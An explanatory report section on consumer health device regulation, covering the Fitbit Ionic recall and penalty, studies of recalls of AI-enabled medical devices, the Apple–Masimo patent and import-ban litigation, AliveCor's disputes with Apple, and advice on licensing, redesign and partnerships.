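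### The Fitbit Ionic

The battery in Fitbit's Ionic smartwatch could overheat and burn the wearer, a problem unrelated to medical device law. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US agency for ordinary consumer goods, requires companies to report such defects immediately.

Fitbit received many reports of its Ionic smartwatch overheating from 2018 into 2020, according to Endurance Sportswire's *Fitbit to Pay $12.5M Fine for Failing to Report Ionic Smartwatch Defect* (2025). In early 2020 it updated the watch's built-in software to reduce the danger, but people continued to report burns. Fitbit did not recall the watch until 2 March 2022, more than a year after Google completed its purchase of the company. By then Fitbit had received at least 115 American reports of overheating and 78 of burns, including two third-degree burns, as well as 40 reports of burns abroad, according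 to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission.

In January 2025 Fitbit agreed to pay a $12.25 million civil penalty to settle the charge that it had knowingly failed to report the defect in time (CPSC, *Fitbit Agrees to Pay $12.25 Million Civil Penalty*, 2025). It also had to maintain internal controls to make sure it complied in future. Fitbit had sold about a million of the watches in the United States, so the penalty came to roughly $12 a watch. Richard Trumka, a CPSC commissioner, said many of the injuries could have been prevented.

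Fitbit reasonably tried a software fix first, since an update could reach customers faster than a replacement battery. But it should have kept the regulator informed, especially once the burns continued. A company used to solving problems through updates may be slow to accept that it has to recall a product.

### How often companies recall AI devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 medical AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found that 60 of them (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, with 109 events.

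Of the 182 recall events involving AI devices, 43% happened within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Among all AI devices, about 3.4% had a recall in their first year.

Lee and colleagues also found that a device with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after they adjusted for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. Tinglong Dai, who led the study, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not been through clinical trials. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Dai and his colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early, though the study didn't test this.

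The count of 182 overstates the number of separate faults, because the researchers counted each combination of a recall number and a device. One fault in four related products could count four times. The study also left out software updates that companies didn't label as recalls, so a firm that fixed faults without reporting them would look safer than one that reported them. The health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

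A later study found weaker evidence that missing validation leads to recalls. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices until August 2024, and 43 of them were recalled. Half of these recalls came within 458 days of authorisation.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
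| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Not conducted | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The raw difference was large, but much of it disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. They estimated that a typical device with a clinical study had a 3.7% chance of a recall in its first year, compared with 4.9% for one without. The uncertainty around both figures was much larger than the gap between them.

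Whether the product included hardware mattered more. Companies had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of those that were software alone. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for this, so their result may partly reflect the kinds of product that get cleared without clinical studies. These two studies don't establish that testing medical AI on patients would prevent many recalls, though there are good reasons to do it.

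### Whether fast updates make devices safer

Software companies often argue that updating quickly is a safety measure. If a company has a working fix for a dangerous fault, every week of delay leaves patients exposed to that fault. The recall figures give this argument some support. When Lee and colleagues finished collecting data, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. An app maker can also send a correction to every user in a day, which is impossible for the maker of a faulty battery.

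Tandem's case supports both sides. Its users needed a fix quickly, but an update had caused the problem, and the first fix didn't fully work. A quick release also protects only the people who install it, and Tandem warned investors that some customers might never install the new version.

The recall studies can't settle the argument because they don't show how many recalls began with an update or how many injuries quick updates prevented. To compare the two, researchers would need release histories and complaint records, which companies rarely publish.

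Companies have the strongest case for releasing a change quickly when it closes a security hole or returns a device to the state the FDA cleared. The FDA's guidance lets them release most such fixes without review, although they still have to test them. The case is much weaker for a change in what a device detects, because users rarely notice a missed arrhythmia in time for the company to reverse its mistake.

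New safeguards are the hardest case, because the people who need them are in danger while the company waits for clearance. A PCCP can help if the company foresees the problem. The heart-rate company could have asked in its first application for permission to change how the app handles a weak signal, and promised to test each new version on people with loose watches. But if it had thought of loose watches before clearance, it could probably have fixed the problem before anyone bought the app.

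## Patent disputes with device manufacturers

In January 2024 Apple switched off blood oxygen readings on new watches sold in the United States to get around an import ban. Masimo, a Californian maker of hospital oxygen monitors, had won the ban in a patent dispute. The FDA had not asked for the change, since Apple sold the readings as a wellness feature.

FDA clearance would not have protected Apple from patent claims. The agency reviews whether a device is safe and effective, not whether it infringes a patent. A 510(k) applicant even has to argue that its product closely resembles an earlier one, although that doesn't by itself prove infringement.

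### Why device makers hold strong patents on sensing

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light into the skin. Oxygen-rich blood absorbs the two in different proportions from oxygen-poor blood, so the device can estimate oxygen levels from the light that comes back. Anyone may use this principle, but it is difficult to get a reliable reading from a patient who moves or has poor circulation. Masimo, founded in 1989, introduced technology in 1995 that substantially reduced false alarms in such patients, according to *Apple Inc. v. ITC* (2026), a ruling by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for American patent cases. A technology firm that puts a sensor on a moving wrist faces similar problems, and may find that a device maker has already patented some of the best solutions.

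US law also lets a company file new patent claims on an invention it described years earlier, if it has kept a related application open. The two patents behind the import ban go back to an application from July 2008, but Masimo filed for them on 24 September 2020, nine days after Apple released its first watch with blood oxygen readings. Apple could not have found these patents by searching before the launch, though it could have read Masimo's earlier descriptions and guessed what Masimo might claim next.

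### The talks, the hiring and the trade secrets

Masimo sued Apple in California in January 2020 for patent infringement and theft of trade secrets. It alleged that, before the first Apple Watch came out, Apple had approached Masimo about working together and then hired important members of its staff. One was Michael O'Reilly, Masimo's chief medical officer, who later emailed the FDA on Apple's behalf.

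Another was Marcelo Lamego, the chief technical officer of Masimo's spin-off Cercacor, who joined Apple in 2014. According to Law360, Lamego had privately emailed Tim Cook, offering to help make Apple a leading health brand, but denied in court that he had given Apple any secrets. The Orange County Business Journal's *Masimo Wins Ruling Vs. Apple Ex-Employee* reports that a court in a separate case found he had misappropriated Masimo's secrets. By then he had founded his own oximeter company, so the finding did not settle what Apple had done.

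A jury deadlocked in 2023 on whether Apple had misappropriated Masimo's trade secrets, and Judge James Selna eventually decided the question himself. *Apple Took Masimo IP But No Remedy Warranted, Judge Says* (Berg, 2026) reports that he found Apple had misappropriated two of five alleged secrets but gave Masimo no remedy. Selna refused an injunction partly because Masimo had not shown that money would be an inadequate remedy, according to the judgment quoted in *Judge Sets Final Judgment in Masimo v. Apple* (Ted, 2026). He also held that Masimo could no longer ask for money.

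The other claims failed for various reasons. For example, some of the alleged secrets had no commercial value from being secret, and Masimo had never possessed others. Apple also kept five patents that Masimo had claimed to own. Masimo was partly right about Apple's conduct, but the trade secret case gained it very little.

### The import ban

In June 2021 Masimo also filed a complaint with the US International Trade Commission (ITC), a federal agency that cannot award damages but can order Customs to stop infringing products at the border. The ITC protects a patent only if an American industry connected with it exists or is being set up. To meet this requirement, Masimo relied on its own unfinished watch, which Apple argued was hypothetical. The ITC accepted the prototypes, partly because a Masimo witness described testing one. Patently-O's *Prototype Enough* (2026) counts this issue among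 the most interesting in the case.

The ITC ruled against Apple in October 2023, and an import ban took effect on 26 December after the Biden administration declined to overturn the ruling. The ban covered the Apple Watch Series 9 and Ultra 2, Apple's latest models at the time.

Apple then looked for a design that the patents didn't cover. A product infringes a patent claim only if it has every element of the claim or an equivalent. One of Masimo's claims describes a device worn on the body with two sets of lights, four light detectors under a curved surface with openings, and a processor that calculates the oxygen level. Apple kept the watch's hardware and changed what the software did with it.

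| | Original watch | From January 2024 | From August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records the light signals | Watch | Switched off | Watch |
| Calculates blood oxygen | Watch | Switched off | iPhone |
| Shows the result | Watch | Switched off | iPhone |
| Import into the US | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |

In the first redesign, the watch disabled the feature when paired with an iPhone. Masimo objected that an owner could break the phone's software restrictions and install another program to turn the feature back on. Customs rejected this argument because the products could not infringe unless somebody modified them.

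Apple asked U.S. Customs and Border Protection (Customs) about the second redesign in March 2024. In January 2025, Customs decided that the watch and phone together still infringed. Apple then sent five watches to Chicago without phones, and Customs detained them. On 1 August, Customs ruled that watches imported alone could enter, according to its *Internal Advice Request* (2025).

Masimo had taken part in both earlier proceedings, but learned of this one only when Apple announced the feature's return on 14 August. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), Masimo accused Customs of reversing itself without a hearing and nullifying the ban. Masimo's objection to the lack of a hearing was reasonable, since Customs says that both sides should normally take part. But a hearing probably wouldn't have changed the result. The U.S. International Trade Commission examined the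 redesigned watches with both companies present and closed the case on 17 April 2026, concluding that they don't infringe, according to its *Certain Light-Based Physiological Measurement Devices and Components Thereof* (2026). Masimo's lawsuit against Customs ended the same month.

The Federal Circuit upheld Masimo's original ban on 19 March. The ban remains valid, but it covers a design that Apple no longer needs.

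### The $634 million verdict

Masimo won its largest award over a different patent. On 14 November 2025 a California jury found that the watch's workout mode and its alerts for high and low heart rates infringed a pulse oximetry patent that had expired in 2022. The jury awarded Masimo $634 million.

The patent covered a "patient monitor", and much of the trial was about whether a watch could be one. Apple called the alert feature a fitness aid. Its lawyers pointed out that the alerts work only after ten minutes of inactivity and not during workouts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Masimo Wins $634 Million in Apple Watch-Alerts Patent Trial*. Apple later told the court that the alerts would miss many important medical events. The jury wasn't persuaded that these limits mattered, but its verdict was about a term in one patent and doesn't make the watch a medical device under FDA rules.

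The verdict covered 43 million watches, according to 9to5Mac (2025), so the award comes to about $15 a watch. Apple had argued for $3 million to $6 million, or roughly 7 to 14 cents a watch, while Masimo had sought up to $981 million.

Selna upheld the verdict in his final judgment of 20 July 2026 but ruled that the infringement was not wilful. On 5 October he ordered Apple to pay another $184.2 million in interest for the period before the judgment. This brought the total to more than $818 million, according to *Apple ordered to pay Masimo $184M in interest on patent damages* (Taylor, 2026). Danaher, a large American maker of medical and laboratory equipment, had bought Masimo in June for $9.9 billion.

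Masimo appealed on the day of the final judgment, although it had won. *Masimo keeps $634m smartwatch award and moves to appeal* (Hockley, 2026) reports that the company is contesting several earlier orders, including one from 2023 on lost profits. Apple said after the verdict that it would appeal too, but it is unclear whether it has filed. The ITC's decision on the redesigned watches was also open to appeal, but there seems to be no public confirmation that Masimo appealed it.

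### Apple's side

Apple says Masimo asserted more than 25 patents against it and that most turned out to be invalid, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Must Pay Masimo $634 Million in Smartwatch Patent Case* (2025). This is a fair point about Masimo's approach, but it doesn't help Apple with the patents that survived. In January 2023 the US patent office declined to open a review of the two patents behind the ban.

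Apple also argued that Masimo had waited 12 years to write its claims so that it could study Apple's watches first. The ITC's judge found that Masimo had been pursuing related patents throughout that time, and Apple had no evidence that Masimo drafted the claims to fit Apple's product. The Federal Circuit upheld that finding.

Apple sued Masimo over the design of Masimo's watch and won $250 in October 2024. MacRumors' *Apple Wins Symbolic $250 in Masimo Watch Patent Trial* (2024) calls the award symbolic. Masimo's law firm, Knobbe Martens, counts the case as a victory for Masimo.

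Apple argued that the ban deprived its customers of a useful health feature. People who bought a watch during those 19 months did go without it, and nothing suggests that the readings were unsafe. But Apple had told customers not to use the readings for medical purposes, which makes it harder to argue that anyone's health depended on them. Someone who needed to check their oxygen level could also buy a cheap fingertip oximeter.

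### AliveCor against Apple

AliveCor, whose ECG strap for the Apple Watch had FDA clearance, also won an infringement ruling at the ITC but lost its patents. In December 2022 the patent office's appeal board held that all the claims in three AliveCor patents were invalid. About three weeks later the ITC ruled that Apple had infringed two of the three and ordered an import ban, but suspended the ban while AliveCor appealed the board's decision.

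The two rulings could both stand because the ITC requires clearer proof that a patent is invalid than the patent office does. On 7 March 2025 the Federal Circuit set aside the infringement finding because it had confirmed that the patents were invalid (*AliveCor, Inc. v. ITC*, 2025). The ITC then dismissed AliveCor's complaint, and the ban never took effect.

AliveCor brought a separate competition case against Apple over access to heart-rate data. AliveCor's app used the Apple Watch's heart-rate readings to suggest when someone should take an ECG. AliveCor said Apple changed how the watch calculated heart rate in 2018 and that the new data were not good enough for the app. Apple said the change made the readings more accurate. A federal judge ruled for Apple in early 2024 without a trial. Competition law may therefore not guarantee access to a platform owner's data, so a company whose product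 depends on that data has reason to seek a guarantee by contract.

### Talks and hiring

Most partnerships never reach court, so readers can't judge from these disputes how often talks fail or whether device makers usually offer fair licences. Dexcom and Verily, for example, renegotiated their contract and brought a glucose sensor to market. Apple could also afford years of litigation that might have bankrupted a start-up.

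A technology firm can reduce its risk of a dispute by holding its first meetings with a device maker without exchanging confidential information. Public information about the product and a rough price are often enough to decide whether to continue. If the firm does need secrets, it should agree in writing what they are, who may see them and what happens to them if the talks fail. Engineers working on a competing sensor should stay out of the talks, and their dated notebooks can later show that they solved a problem independently.

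A firm may generally recruit from a device maker, but it should tell new employees not to bring files with them, and it should keep those employees off closely related work for a while. An unsolicited offer like Lamego's email to Cook should go to the legal department before anyone discusses technology.

Device makers can learn from Masimo's difficulties to define their trade secrets precisely before talks begin, because a judge may not protect a general method of doing business.

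### When to license and when to redesign

A licence makes most sense when the patent looks valid and the firm has no good alternative design. A licence at a few dollars a watch could have cost Apple far less than $15 plus interest. But a firm that paid for every patent a rival asserted would waste a lot of money, as AliveCor's case suggests. A sensible compromise is to challenge the weakest patents and negotiate over the others. A redesign can also avoid a ban, but not damages for products already sold.

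Mintz's *Federal Circuit Affirms ITC Exclusion Order Against Apple Watch* (2026) recommends that patent owners seek damages in court alongside an import ban. Masimo used different patents in court and at the International Trade Commission (ITC). If it had used the same ones, Apple could have had the court case put on hold until the ITC finished. The litigator Scott Daniels noted in Bloomberg Government's *Masimo’s Twin Wins Over Apple Boost Leverage in Watch-Tech War* that the court verdict gave Masimo less bargaining power than one might expect, because Apple could appeal.

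Engineers can make a redesign easier by keeping the recording, calculation and display of a measurement in separate pieces of software. Apple could then switch off one feature without disabling the watch, and later restore it to watches it had already sold. A redesign is also easier if other features don't depend on the disputed one. Apple's sleep apnoea alerts use a motion sensor, so the company could launch them in the United States in 2024 while blood oxygen measurement was switched off. Samsung's version relies on blood oxygen readings, so a similar ban could have disabled it.

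Moving a calculation would take longer for a cleared device, because the change might need a new 510(k). The company might have nothing to sell in the meantime, so it should test an alternative design before it loses a case.

### What a ban does to patients

An ITC import ban applies only at the border, so people who already owned an Apple Watch with blood oxygen readings kept the feature. They would have had trouble getting it only when they needed a new watch.

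An import ban could do more harm to people who use a glucose monitor, because they must replace the sensor every week or two. Their monitors would stop working soon after imported sensors ran out. The US International Trade Commission (ITC) must consider the public interest before it bans a product, and may decide against a ban for that reason. A glucose monitor manufacturer facing a possible ban should tell the ITC early how many patients rely on the device and how long they would need to switch to another. It should also keep enough sensors in the country to supply them while they switch.
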